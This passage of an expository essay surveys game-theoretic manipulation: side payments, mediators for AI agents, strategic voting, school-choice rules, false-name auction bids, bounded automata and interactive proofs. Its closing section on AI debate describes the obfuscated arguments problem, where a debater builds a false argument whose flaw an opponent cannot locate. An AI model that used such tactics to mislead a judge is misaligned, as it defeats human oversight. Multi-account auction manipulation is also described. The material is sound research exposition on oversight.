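The learners didn't reach the predicted outcome. Row learned to refuse and play Top, and Column learned to answer with Left. If Column begins by trying all her plans equally often, refusing and playing Top earns Row an average of 8.5, while paying and playing Bottom earns him 4.5. Column soon learns to punish refusal by playing Left, which reduces his payoff to 6. But by then he hardly ever pays, so she gets little practice in responding to payment and still sometimes plays Left after it, which would give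 him 2 instead of 7. Refusing remains his better choice as long as she makes this mistake more than a fifth of the time.

An outsider facing such learners would lose 2 instead of earning 3. But Column would still profit from making the offer herself, and Row would end up with less than if he had paid. The learners reached the predicted outcome when Row could make his counter-offer or when the second outsider carried out its threat. All the simulations used the same base game, so they show that backward induction can fail in that game but not how often it would fail in others.

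### When every player can offer payments

If one player can make binding offers, the others may be able to as well. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2005) shows that when players announce their offers simultaneously and then play the altered game, they often fail to reach an efficient outcome, one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Many economists would instead expect the offers to help everyone. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people with clear property rights who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome.

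In the opening example, two people can each pay 5 toward something they both use. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth 3 to each.

| | Second contributes | Second doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **First doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without payments neither player contributes. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then never worse than not contributing, and if both contribute, each gets 2.

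But the first player can do better with a different offer. She promises the second player 1.1 if he contributes alone and 5 if they both contribute. He now prefers to contribute whether or not she does, and she prefers not to, because she would owe him 5 if she also contributed. He therefore contributes alone and she pays him only 1.1, which leaves her with 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 and him with 0.1.

She can get 2.9 whatever he offers by promising to return his payments and adding her own two promises. He can do the same to her. Mutual contribution gives them only 4 in total, so at least one of them always gets less than 2.9 from it and has a reason to disrupt it.

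Nobody in this example lacks information, and the contracts cost nothing to write or enforce. Jackson and Wilkie trace the failure to each player's attempt to manipulate the others. They found that side payments can even make every equilibrium inefficient in a game that had an efficient one without them. Payments produce efficient outcomes in some games, including some versions of price competition and shared-resource overuse, and the results are more favourable with three or more players. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players who take turns making offers can preserve some efficient equilibria that simultaneous offers would destroy.

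### Mediators

A mediator can sometimes achieve what side payments can't. In one version, it acts for any player who chooses to use it, and the others act for themselves. Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both suspects if both use it, but defects for a suspect who uses it alone. If one suspect uses it, the other gets 3 by using it too and at most 1 by staying out, so it is an equilibrium for both to use it. This costs the mediator nothing, whereas an outside party limited to rewards would have to pay 4. The mediator works like the programs that read each other's code, except that the suspects need to understand only one program.

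Someone still has to choose what the mediator does, and the mediator, like those programs, can support the lopsided payoffs of 4⅓ and 1. A more capable player who designed the mediator could take nearly all the gains from cooperation while leaving everyone free to opt out.

In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) use "mediator" more broadly, for anyone who shapes incentives, information or available actions. They argue that platforms should mediate between the AI agents that people and firms deploy, because if each user picks the agent that is best for them, the result may be poor for everyone. In one example, two firms choose a format for their negotiating agents to communicate in.

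| | Second uses free text | Second uses structured messages |
|---|---|---|
| **First uses free text** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **First uses structured messages** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

The platform promises the first firm 6 if it uses free text while the second uses structured messages. Free text is then always better for the first firm, so the second uses it too and the platform pays nothing. The same kind of promise to the second firm would have given the first firm 3 and the second 5, so the platform can choose which firm gets more. It could instead toss a coin to decide which format to recommend to both. Each firm would then get 4 on average, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation.

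Mediation that raises the combined payoff can leave one side worse off. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two parties bargain over a contract, and one can give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Banning the tool raises their combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the payoff of the party that would have used it from 3.90 to 3.85.

### What the manipulator needs

A party that never expects to pay must still convince the players that it could. In the example with the two internet lines, it has to promise the first player more than 1 and the second more than 4. The players might not believe a poor party, while a rich one could select the same equilibrium without spending anything. The party also has to observe what the players do, and someone has to enforce the payments. Madmon and Tennenholtz think this is realistic on platforms that already charge for computing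 or data, but not among open-source agents with no central authority.

The outside party must also know the players' payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which only the player herself knows which of two games she is in. The outside party wants her to choose Up in the first game, where Down pays 7 more, and Down in the second, where Up pays 1 more. It sees only her action, so it has to make the same promises in both games. No promises can work, because the payment for Up would have to be at least 7 more than the payment for Down to succeed in the first game, and at least 1 less to succeed in the second.

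Computation is a weaker obstacle. Eidenbenz and colleagues show that finding the cheapest promises for a whole set of acceptable outcomes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every large game. *Game Implementation* (2022) reports that Monderer and Tennenholtz's fast method for a related problem doesn't always find the cheapest promises. But a manipulator can aim for a single outcome and calculate its price directly from the formula.

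The best defence is to commit before the offer arrives. If Row could visibly bind himself to play Bottom, Column would play Right and the subsidy would have no effect. Row would get 10 by playing as he had meant to anyway. Binding himself to give away any payment for playing Top would also work, as long as Column knew about it. Committing only to refuse all demands for fees is weaker. It would deter an outsider, who loses 2 if Row refuses, but Column would still pay the subsidy because she gains from it even when Row refuses.

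## Gaming shared rules: votes, auctions and matching

A player who can't change anyone's payoffs may still profit from rules that everyone shares. Votes, auctions and school admissions are mechanisms, which are fixed rules that turn people's reports into an outcome. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no player can gain by reporting falsely, whatever the others report.

In writing on voting, "manipulation" means any profitable false report, which is narrower than the sense used so far. A voter who misreports her preferences does not change the other voters' payoffs, information or beliefs, so by the earlier test her gain comes from skill.

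Suppose three committee members choose among four sites by the Borda count, which gives 3 points to a member's first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Two members rank the sites A, B, C, D. The third ranks them B, A, C, D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points from the first two members** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total if the third votes honestly** | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
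| **Total if the third votes B, C, D, A** | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

By moving A from second place to last, the third member gets her favourite, B, although the other two prefer A. But if they guess her plan and put B last, voting A, C, D, B, then A and C tie with 6 points each. C might then win, although all three members think it only third best.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A better voting rule can't remove the problem altogether. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that a voting rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins, if it meets all of these conditions:

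- It always picks exactly one winner and doesn't use chance.
- Each of at least three alternatives wins for some combination of ballots.
- Voters may rank the alternatives in any order.
- It is strategy-proof.

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses blocking groups, which are groups of voters who can stop any alternative from winning by all ranking the same other alternative above it. Under the conditions above, all the voters together form a blocking group. However the voters are divided in two, one side is blocking, and the voters common to any two blocking groups also form a blocking group. So when a blocking group is split in two, one of the parts is also blocking. Repeated splitting leaves a single voter who can block everything except her favourite.

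Relaxing any of the first three conditions makes it possible to avoid the problem. Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two alternatives. Choosing the median vote is also strategy-proof if the alternatives lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal. If three people want to spend 10, 20 and 60, the median is 20, and the person who wants 60 can't raise it by asking for 100.

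Adding chance to a voting rule does less to prevent manipulation. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) describes Gibbard's 1977 result that if a strategy-proof rule uses chance and never picks an alternative when everyone prefers another, it must draw a voter at random and choose that voter's favourite. The theorem does not apply to auctions with payments, because the designer can assume that every bidder would rather pay less.

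### Sincere and strategic families

The theorem doesn't establish who benefits from misreporting. Between 1999 and 2005, Boston's public schools assigned over 75,000 students by a rule that favoured families who understood it. In the first round, each school considered only the students who had ranked it first and admitted them in order of priority until it was full. In the second round, schools with seats left considered students who had ranked them second, and so on. A student rejected by her first choice might therefore find her second choice full, even if she had high priority there.

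A parents' group with about 180 members advised families to rank a less popular school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. Meanwhile, nearly 20 percent of students ranked oversubscribed schools first and second, and 27 percent of those students got none of the schools they had listed.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) models sincere families, who always rank schools honestly, alongside sophisticated families, who submit whichever ranking gets them the best result given what the others submit. In an example based on the paper's, Ana and Ben are sophisticated, Cleo is sincere, and three schools have one seat each. School A gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cleo. School B gives priority to Cleo, then Ben, then Ana.

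| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True ranking** | B, A, C | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| **Boston rule, all honest** | C | B | A |
| **Boston rule, equilibrium** | A | B | C |
| **Deferred acceptance, all honest** | A | C | B |

If everyone is honest under the Boston rule, Ana ends up at her last choice. She does better by ranking A first, because she has priority over Cleo there. Cleo would then like to go to B, where she has the highest priority, but Ben took that seat in the first round.

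In 2005 Boston voted to switch to deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had published in 1962. Schools admit students only provisionally, and a student who is turned away applies to her next choice with her priority intact. In the example, Ana loses B to Ben and applies to A, where she displaces Cleo. Cleo then displaces Ben at B, and he goes to C. Under this rule students can't gain by misreporting their preferences, so guessing other families' rankings no longer helps them.

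Pathak and Sönmez's theorem compares deferred acceptance with the equilibrium of the Boston rule that is at least as good for every student as any other. In that equilibrium, every sophisticated student does at least as well as she would under deferred acceptance. Other equilibria can leave sophisticated students worse off than deferred acceptance would. Suppose two sophisticated students want different schools, but each has priority only at the school the other wants. If each puts the school where she has priority at the top of her list to be safe, neither can gain by changing her ranking alone, though deferred acceptance would have given both their first choice. Such cases seem rare, since in simulations with Boston data the choice of equilibrium affected, on average, fewer than one of roughly 3,000 students.

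Under the Boston rule, a sincere student can still overtake another sincere student who ranked the same school lower, so the theorem does not imply that every sincere student loses. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) found that in large markets where many students share the same priority, many sincere and many strategic students prefer the Boston rule, while many of each prefer deferred acceptance.

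Pathak and Sönmez also show that when a sincere student becomes sophisticated, in the best equilibrium the other sophisticated students never gain and may lose. That may explain why the leader of the parents' group opposed the change. According to Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, fairness to unsophisticated families was a critical argument for the change. Versions of the old rule survived elsewhere, and *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists examples from Barcelona, Beijing, Charlotte and Chinese college admissions.

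Deferred acceptance stops Ben from gaining by misreporting, but he could still gain if Cleo misreported. Suppose he persuades her that she has no chance at B and should rank C second. Ana still displaces her at A, so Cleo goes to C and Ben keeps B. A strategy-proof rule doesn't prevent manipulation in the wider sense.

### Rules that are hard to manipulate

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed a different safeguard, a voting rule that is easy to apply but hard to exploit. They first showed that many common rules are easy to exploit. A voter who wants B to win puts B first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who could go there without beating B. If no remaining candidate can fill the next place without beating B, no ballot can make B win. In the committee vote, A can't go second, but C can, and D can then go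 third, which leaves A last. With 20 candidates, this method needs at most 190 checks, although there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ballots.

Their harder rule is similar to one that chess federations use. A candidate's score is the number of head-to-head contests won minus the number lost. If candidates tie, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving one candidate up the ballot may now help a rival who defeated that candidate, so the voter can't fill the places one at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a successful false ballot exists is NP-hard.

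A worst-case result like this gives little protection against manipulation, because it shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem likewise shows only that some elections are manipulable. They also granted that effective shortcuts for manipulators might exist.

The single transferable vote (STV) repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of candidates is unlimited. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), Toby Walsh tested millions of single-winner elections, using random, correlated and real votes. In almost every case, however, his program quickly found a successful false ballot or proved that none existed. With 128 candidates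 and 128 voters, it took about three minutes on average, compared with almost two hours for an earlier algorithm. The slowest cases were elections with many voters and many candidates, where a single voter could rarely change the result.

*Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) found hard cases for a group trying to manipulate the veto rule. These cases arose when the votes were highly correlated and the election was deadlocked, but adding one uncorrelated voter made them easy.

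Others asked how often a random election can be manipulated. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that, if a rule for three candidates isn't close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners, a random false ballot succeeds with non-negligible probability. In *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel prove a similar result for elections with four or more candidates where the rule treats all candidates alike, and conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

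Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended this to rules that treat candidates differently. Suppose there are n voters and k candidates, and all ballots are equally likely. Let ε be the smallest share of elections in which the outcome would have to change for the rule to become unmanipulable. The probability that some voter can gain by misreporting is then at least

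ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

With ten voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻²²¹, so it is useless as an estimate. It matters in theory because it falls only polynomially as the election grows, which means opportunities to manipulate can't become exponentially rare. Walsh's experiments are better evidence about elections of realistic size.

Computational hardness protects even less against a stronger computer. A known algorithm for manipulating STV needs at most roughly 1.62ᵐ steps per voter with m candidates. For 30 candidates this is about 2 million steps per voter, which a laptop can manage. A computer a million times faster could handle almost 60 candidates in the same time. A rule that only machines can exploit may be worse than one that anyone can exploit, because only the machines would have the advantage that sophisticated families had in Boston.

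### Voting with partial information

Limited information may be a better safeguard, because these results assume that the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its voter's preferences and one other kind of information, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first.

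Holliday and colleagues compared eight voting rules and generated voters' preferences in three ways. In two of these settings, large enough neural networks gained by manipulating every rule when they knew only which candidate in each pair most voters preferred. The gains were much larger under some rules than others, and the Borda count was especially easy to exploit. The networks also learned to exploit Nanson's rule, which is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates is unlimited.

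The networks gained little under instant runoff, the single-winner form of STV, although a manipulator with full information could gain quite a lot. Minimax and Split Cycle, two rules based on head-to-head contests, were the most resistant to manipulation overall. In the third setting, where voters preferred candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating either rule.

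These results may understate the threat from a more capable system. The networks were simple, and each tried to manipulate on behalf of a single voter. A system with detailed records of the voters might also predict their ballots, which would bring it closer to full information.

### False names and collusion

A proof that a mechanism is strategy-proof covers only the moves in its model. It does not cover lying to one's own learning agent, as in Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions, or pretending to be several bidders.

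The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several items. It allocates the items to maximize the total value that the bidders report. Each winner pays the amount by which her presence reduces the value that the others receive. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy if each bidder uses only one name.

Suppose two licences together are worth 10 to Rita and 8 to Omar, and one licence alone is worth nothing to either. If both bid honestly, Rita wins and pays 8. But Omar can open two accounts and use each to bid 10 for one licence. The two bids total 20, which beats Rita's 10, so Omar wins both licences.

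The first account owes the difference between the value the other bidders would have received without it and the value they receive now. Without it, they would have received 10, either from Rita's bid or from the second account's. With it, the second account still receives 10, so the first account owes nothing. The second account owes nothing either. Omar gets both licences for free, although Rita values them more.

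*The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) showed that the VCG auction is vulnerable to false names in this way, and proved that no auction of this kind can rule out gains from false names and still guarantee an efficient outcome. Selling the two licences only as a pair would stop Omar, but it could waste a licence if bidders wanted one each. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presented an auction that resists false names. It did better in simulations than always selling everything as one bundle, though it isn't always efficient.

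Checking identities would preserve the original auction, but in *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms*, Yokoo considered it virtually impossible to identify every participant on the internet. An AI system that could run many convincing accounts would make identification even harder.

Two real people who each want one licence could use Omar's trick by agreeing to overbid. Collusion also works in an ordinary second-price auction. If three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 3, the first normally wins and pays 8. If the second agrees to stay out, the first pays only 3, and the two can share the 5 saved. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only gains that a player can make alone.

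In Walsh's experiments with single transferable vote elections, a group voting as a block could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time once it had roughly √n members, where n is both the number of other voters and the number of candidates. In such an election with 100 other voters, that means about ten people, or one person with ten false identities.

### When the operator cheats

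The operator of a mechanism can also cheat. In a sealed second-price auction with bids of 10 and 8, a dishonest auctioneer could tell the winner that the second bid was 9.9. The winner sees only her own bid, so she can't detect the lie.

Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call a mechanism credible if the operator can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single participant would detect. In *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020), they study auctions of one item that maximise the seller's expected revenue and in which only the winner pays. Such an auction can have only two of these three properties:

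| Auction | Everyone bids once, at the same time | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second-price** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **First-price** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Ascending** | No | Yes | Yes |

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the second-last bidder drops out at 8. The auctioneer could invent another bidder and continue to 9, but the remaining bidder's value is above 9 only half the time. Continuing would therefore earn the auctioneer 4.5 on average, less than the certain 8 from stopping.

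That argument assumes the auctioneer doesn't know what the item is worth to the remaining bidder. An auctioneer who could predict that she would pay 9.9 would gain by pushing the price that high. A first-price auction is safer in this respect, because the winner pays what she bid. But bidders have to guess how far they can lower their bids and still win, so those who predict better have an advantage.

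### Rules that are obviously safe

A strategy-proof rule protects people only if they recognise that honesty is their best strategy. A bidder who values an item at 10 in a sealed second-price auction may consider bidding 9, which never helps. If the highest rival bid is below 9, she pays the same either way, and if it is between 9 and 10, she misses a profitable purchase. But someone who doesn't separate these cases may notice only that a bid of 9 could win at a low price and that a bid of 10 could lose.

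Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) sets a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where another strategy first departs from it, its worst possible outcome from there is at least as good as the other's best. In an ascending auction, staying in until the price reaches 10 is obviously dominant for a bidder who values the item at 10. Dropping out at 6 gives her a payoff of zero, and staying in until 10 can't give her less. Once the price reaches 10, dropping out gives her zero, and staying in longer can't give her more.

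Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't reason case by case can still recognise it as dominant. In his laboratory experiments, people chose the dominant strategy significantly more often in obviously strategy-proof mechanisms than in equivalent ones that were only strategy-proof. Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms should also make people harder to mislead. For example, anyone who urges the bidder to drop out at 6 is asking her to accept a certain payoff of zero when she could do better at no risk.

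This protection rules out many useful mechanisms. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that stable matching rules such as deferred acceptance are not, in general, obviously strategy-proof. A simpler rule lets students choose in turn from the remaining seats. Cleo could see which schools were still open and take the one she liked best, so Ben couldn't easily talk her into a worse choice. But if Ana chose first, she would take school B, even though it gives both Cleo and Ben priority over her.

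## Greater computing power and limited opponents

Rules that are hard to manipulate and auctions that are obviously safe both depend on how much a player can work out. Game theorists often study such limits by letting a simple machine play for the limited player, an idea that Robert Aumann proposed. The machine is a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of internal states and starts in one of them. Each state prescribes an action, and the other player's action determines the next state. Tit for tat needs two states:

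| State | Action | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (start)** | Cooperate | Stay in 1 | Go to 2 |
| **2** | Defect | Go to 1 | Stay in 2 |

If the machine could never leave state 2, it would cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever. A machine that always defects needs only one state. The complexity of a strategy is the number of states in the smallest machine that can carry it out. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) distinguishes this from the complexity of choosing a strategy. The model fits a clever person who has to leave the play to a simple device.

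Such limits can help both players. Backward induction rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts exactly ten rounds. But cooperation throughout is an equilibrium if neither player's machine can have more than nine states and both use the machine that defects forever after the first defection. A player could gain only by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which earns 32 instead of 30. Defecting from round nine onwards earns exactly 30, and starting earlier earns less. While the other machine keeps cooperating, every round looks the same, so a machine has to count the rounds with its own states, and defecting only in the tenth takes ten states. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can survive even very large limits on complexity.

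In a 1986 paper, Ariel Rubinstein considered players who want a small machine as well as a high payoff. In the pair above, neither machine ever uses its second state. A player who wanted to save states would drop that state and always cooperate, and the other player would then do better by always defecting. Rubinstein found that this preference for smaller machines rules out many equilibria of the infinitely repeated game.

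### The tyranny of the weak

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, limit only one player. She must choose a finite automaton, while her opponent can use any strategy, however complex. The paper's subtitle, "The Tyranny of the Weak", refers to the limited player's advantage, which she has only in some games.

In a repeated zero-sum game, the unlimited player can push a limited opponent's long-run average payoff down to the opponent's security value. One way is to number all the machines the opponent could be using and assume she is using the first one that fits her moves so far. The unlimited player predicts that machine's next move and plays the best reply. Each wrong prediction eliminates a machine, and the opponent's real machine is on the list, so the wrong predictions eventually stop.

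The weaker player's machine can't randomize, so her security value here is only the payoff she can guarantee with a fixed action. In Matching Pennies, a machine that repeats heads, heads, tails eventually loses every round to an opponent who learns the pattern.

In other games, a wrong guess can do permanent harm. If a machine responds to any defection by defecting forever, an opponent that defects once to test it will never get it to cooperate again. Gilboa and Samet therefore restrict the weak player to connected automata, which can return from any state to any other, as tit for tat can. Against such machines, the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, which is to learn how the machine works and then play the best reply to it. The rounds spent on learning don't affect the long-run average payoff.

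A weak player who expects this can choose a machine that exploits it. In Chicken, she picks a one-state machine that always goes straight. Once the unlimited player finds that it never swerves, he swerves from then on. The weak player then gets 4 a round and the unlimited player gets 2, as in Brams's paradox of omniscience.

Gilboa and Samet describe this kind of exploitation as "blackmail". It takes only four states to do something similar in a prisoner's dilemma:

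| State | Action | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (start)** | Cooperate | Go to 2 | Go to 4 |
| **2** | Defect | Go to 1 | Stay in 2 |
| **3** | Defect | Go to 2 | Stay in 3 |
| **4** | Defect | Go to 3 | Stay in 4 |

If the unlimited player always cooperates, the machine alternates between states 1 and 2. The unlimited player gets 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5, while the machine gets 3 and 5, an average of 4. Defecting in state 1 yields 5, but returning to state 1 then takes three rounds of cooperating at a payoff of 0, so the average is only 1.25. Always defecting yields an average of 1 in the long run. The unlimited player's best reply is therefore to cooperate in every round, even though the machine defects in half of them.

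The unlimited player still gets at least its own security value. It could also escape its disadvantage by visibly committing itself before its opponent chooses a machine. Her advantage depends on being unable to change her mind, because if she might replace her machine after a long refusal, the unlimited player could gain by holding out, as a victim of Press and Dyson's extortion can.

Learning the machine can also take a very long time. Suppose a machine with 21 states defects until the other player has made a particular sequence of 20 moves, and returns to the start after any wrong move. There are over a million possible sequences, and the machine's moves reveal nothing about the right one until the other player completes it. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the other player can find the sequence only by playing. A machine's behavior can't stay hidden like this in Matching Pennies,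 because every move it makes wins or loses a penny.

### How much larger a machine must be

Real opponents have limits too. In a 1993 paper in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, Ben-Porath asked how much larger one player's machine must be than the other's for that player to profit in a repeated zero-sum game. Each player chooses a machine, possibly at random. If one machine has n states and the other has n², or any other polynomial in n, the larger machine's advantage disappears as n grows, and each player's average payoff approaches the value of the game.

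A player with a smaller machine can defend herself with a secret random sequence. In Matching Pennies, she can flip a coin 1,000 times and build a machine with 1,000 states that plays the results in order, then repeats them. Suppose her opponent's machine has a million states. It must be in one of them each time her sequence starts. From any given state, the chance that at least 60 percent of its next 1,000 guesses are right is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. The chance that at least one of the million states leads to such a result is therefore at most about 0.2 percent.

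A much larger machine can still win. Ben-Porath constructs one that identifies the opponent's machine from its moves and then switches to a part of itself that plays the best reply. Against a ten-state machine in Matching Pennies, this construction needs about 10²⁴ states. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) found that far fewer are enough against large machines. In Matching Pennies, the larger machine needs roughly 2ᵏ states to predict almost every move of a machine with k states. With 1.999ᵏ states it already predicts nearly all of them, so its accuracy does not jump suddenly at 2ᵏ.

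The opponent's need for exponentially more states gives the weaker player little protection, because a memory of b bits can be in 2ᵇ states. An opponent therefore needs only about 1,000 bits to have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, which is just enough to record her 1,000 coin flips and read them back. Any phone has far more memory than that. A person facing a computer is safer flipping a new coin in every round than relying on a complicated pattern.

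A short game may also protect the limited player. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) studies a limited player against an unrestricted one. According to Neyman and Spencer, if the number of rounds in a zero-sum game grows faster than k log k, an unrestricted opponent can eventually hold a k-state machine to the payoff that a fixed action guarantees. For 1,000 states, k log k is about 10,000 in base 2. Neyman has conjectured that in much shorter games the limited player still gets the game's full value.

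The same threshold matters when the players' interests partly coincide. Under the folk theorem, each player gets at least her security value in equilibrium. Neyman and Spencer show that if her opponent's machine is exponentially larger, this minimum falls to what she can guarantee with a fixed action. The minimum stays the same in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, where a fixed action guarantees the security value.

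### Customers who can't process prices

The weak player in Chicken gains because her simple machine is fixed before the stronger player responds. A stronger player who sets the terms first can use her limits against her. In 1993, Rubinstein described a monopolist who sets complicated prices to separate customers by their ability to process those prices.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. An item is worth $10 to every customer in the high season and $4 in the low season. The seasons are equally likely, and customers see the price but not the season. Able customers can respond to each price separately. Limited customers can only choose a cutoff and buy at every price on one side of it. Supplying the item costs nothing in the low season. In the high season, it costs $6 for an able customer and $12 for a limited one, perhaps because limited customers need more help. The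 seller therefore wants limited customers to buy only in the low season, but can't tell the two groups apart. It announces this policy:

| Price | Season | Times in 100 | Customer's gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$3.80** | Low | 45 | $0.20 |
| **$7** | Low | 5 | −$3 |
| **$9.90** | High | 50 | $0.10 |

Able customers buy at $3.80 and $9.90 and refuse at $7. A limited customer can't follow that rule. Over 100 offers, she would lose $1 by buying at every price, gain $5 by buying only at $9.90, and gain $9 by buying only at $3.80. She therefore buys only at $3.80 and stays away in the high season, as the seller wants.

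The seller earns $537 over 100 offers to one customer of each kind. If it always charged $3.80 in the low season, limited customers would buy at both prices and the seller would earn only $470. Nobody buys at $7, but that price makes the other two harder to use. The limited customer's gain falls from $15 to $9. She can't end up with a loss, because never buying is a rule simple enough for her to follow.

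Michele Piccione and Rubinstein published a related model in 2003, in which people differ in the patterns they can recognise over time. Suppose a market price repeats the pattern low, low, high, high, where low is $1 and high is $3. Each evening a grower decides whether to spend $2 picking fruit to sell the next day. If she remembers only today's price, the next price seems equally likely to be low or high, so she can't expect to make a profit. A grower who remembers the last two days' prices always knows what comes next, so she picks only for high days and makes $1 on each.

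A longer pattern can defeat the second grower too. If the price repeats low, low, low, high, low, high, high, high, remembering two days is useless for predicting the next price, but remembering three is enough to predict it perfectly. The pattern must double in length to defeat each extra day of memory. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that such fluctuations can persist in a market equilibrium even when nothing else about the market changes, and that only the more able participants recognise them.

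### Making a stronger player prove its claims

A limited player can also test what a stronger one tells her. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has little but can flip coins the prover can't see. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave a standard example in 1986 about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other.

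Suppose the first graph joins six points in a ring, and the second joins them in two separate triangles. The prover claims that the graphs aren't isomorphic. In each round:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin and picks the ring for heads or the triangles for tails.
2. She renumbers the points at random and sends the prover the resulting list of lines.
3. The prover says which graph she picked, and she rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

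Suppose the coin lands heads and the renumbered ring has the lines 1–4, 1–6, 2–5, 2–6, 3–4 and 3–5. Starting from point 1, the prover follows the lines to 4, 3, 5, 2, 6 and back to 1. This path passes through all six points, so the prover correctly answers "the ring". In the next round, the coin lands tails and the lines are 1–3, 1–5, 3–5, 2–4, 2–6 and 4–6. The path from 1 now returns after three steps, so the prover answers "the triangles".

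If the two graphs were isomorphic, a renumbered copy of one would be just as likely to come from the other. The prover could then learn nothing about the coin from the list of lines, and would be right only half the time even with unlimited computing power. The chance of passing 20 rounds with a false claim is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. The verifier must keep her coin flips secret, but she doesn't have to trust the prover or know its motives.

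With six points she could check the claim herself. For large graphs, no known way to check it is fast in every case, but renumbering the points is still easy.

Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A verifier who plays badly can therefore check a perfect player's claim that a position is winning.

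However, the claim has to be mathematically precise, and Shamir's method needs access to the details of the computation. Applying it to human judgement would essentially require reading the code that implements that judgement, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

### Debate before a weak judge

Two strong players with opposed interests can help a weak judge answer less precise questions. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. One AI system, Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. Another, Bob, picks a claim he thinks is false, and Alice breaks that one down further. They continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The payoffs are zero-sum, so Bob gains by exposing a flaw.

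Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited time can decide every problem in PSPACE this way. But their proof assumes that Bob can always tell which of Alice's claims is false. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how this assumption can fail. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use prime numbers to show how a debater can make a false claim that an opponent can't pinpoint. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor, and finding one could take too long to be practical. Bob knows that one of her claims about the ranges is false but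 can't say which. This kind of argument also emerged in Barnes's experiments.

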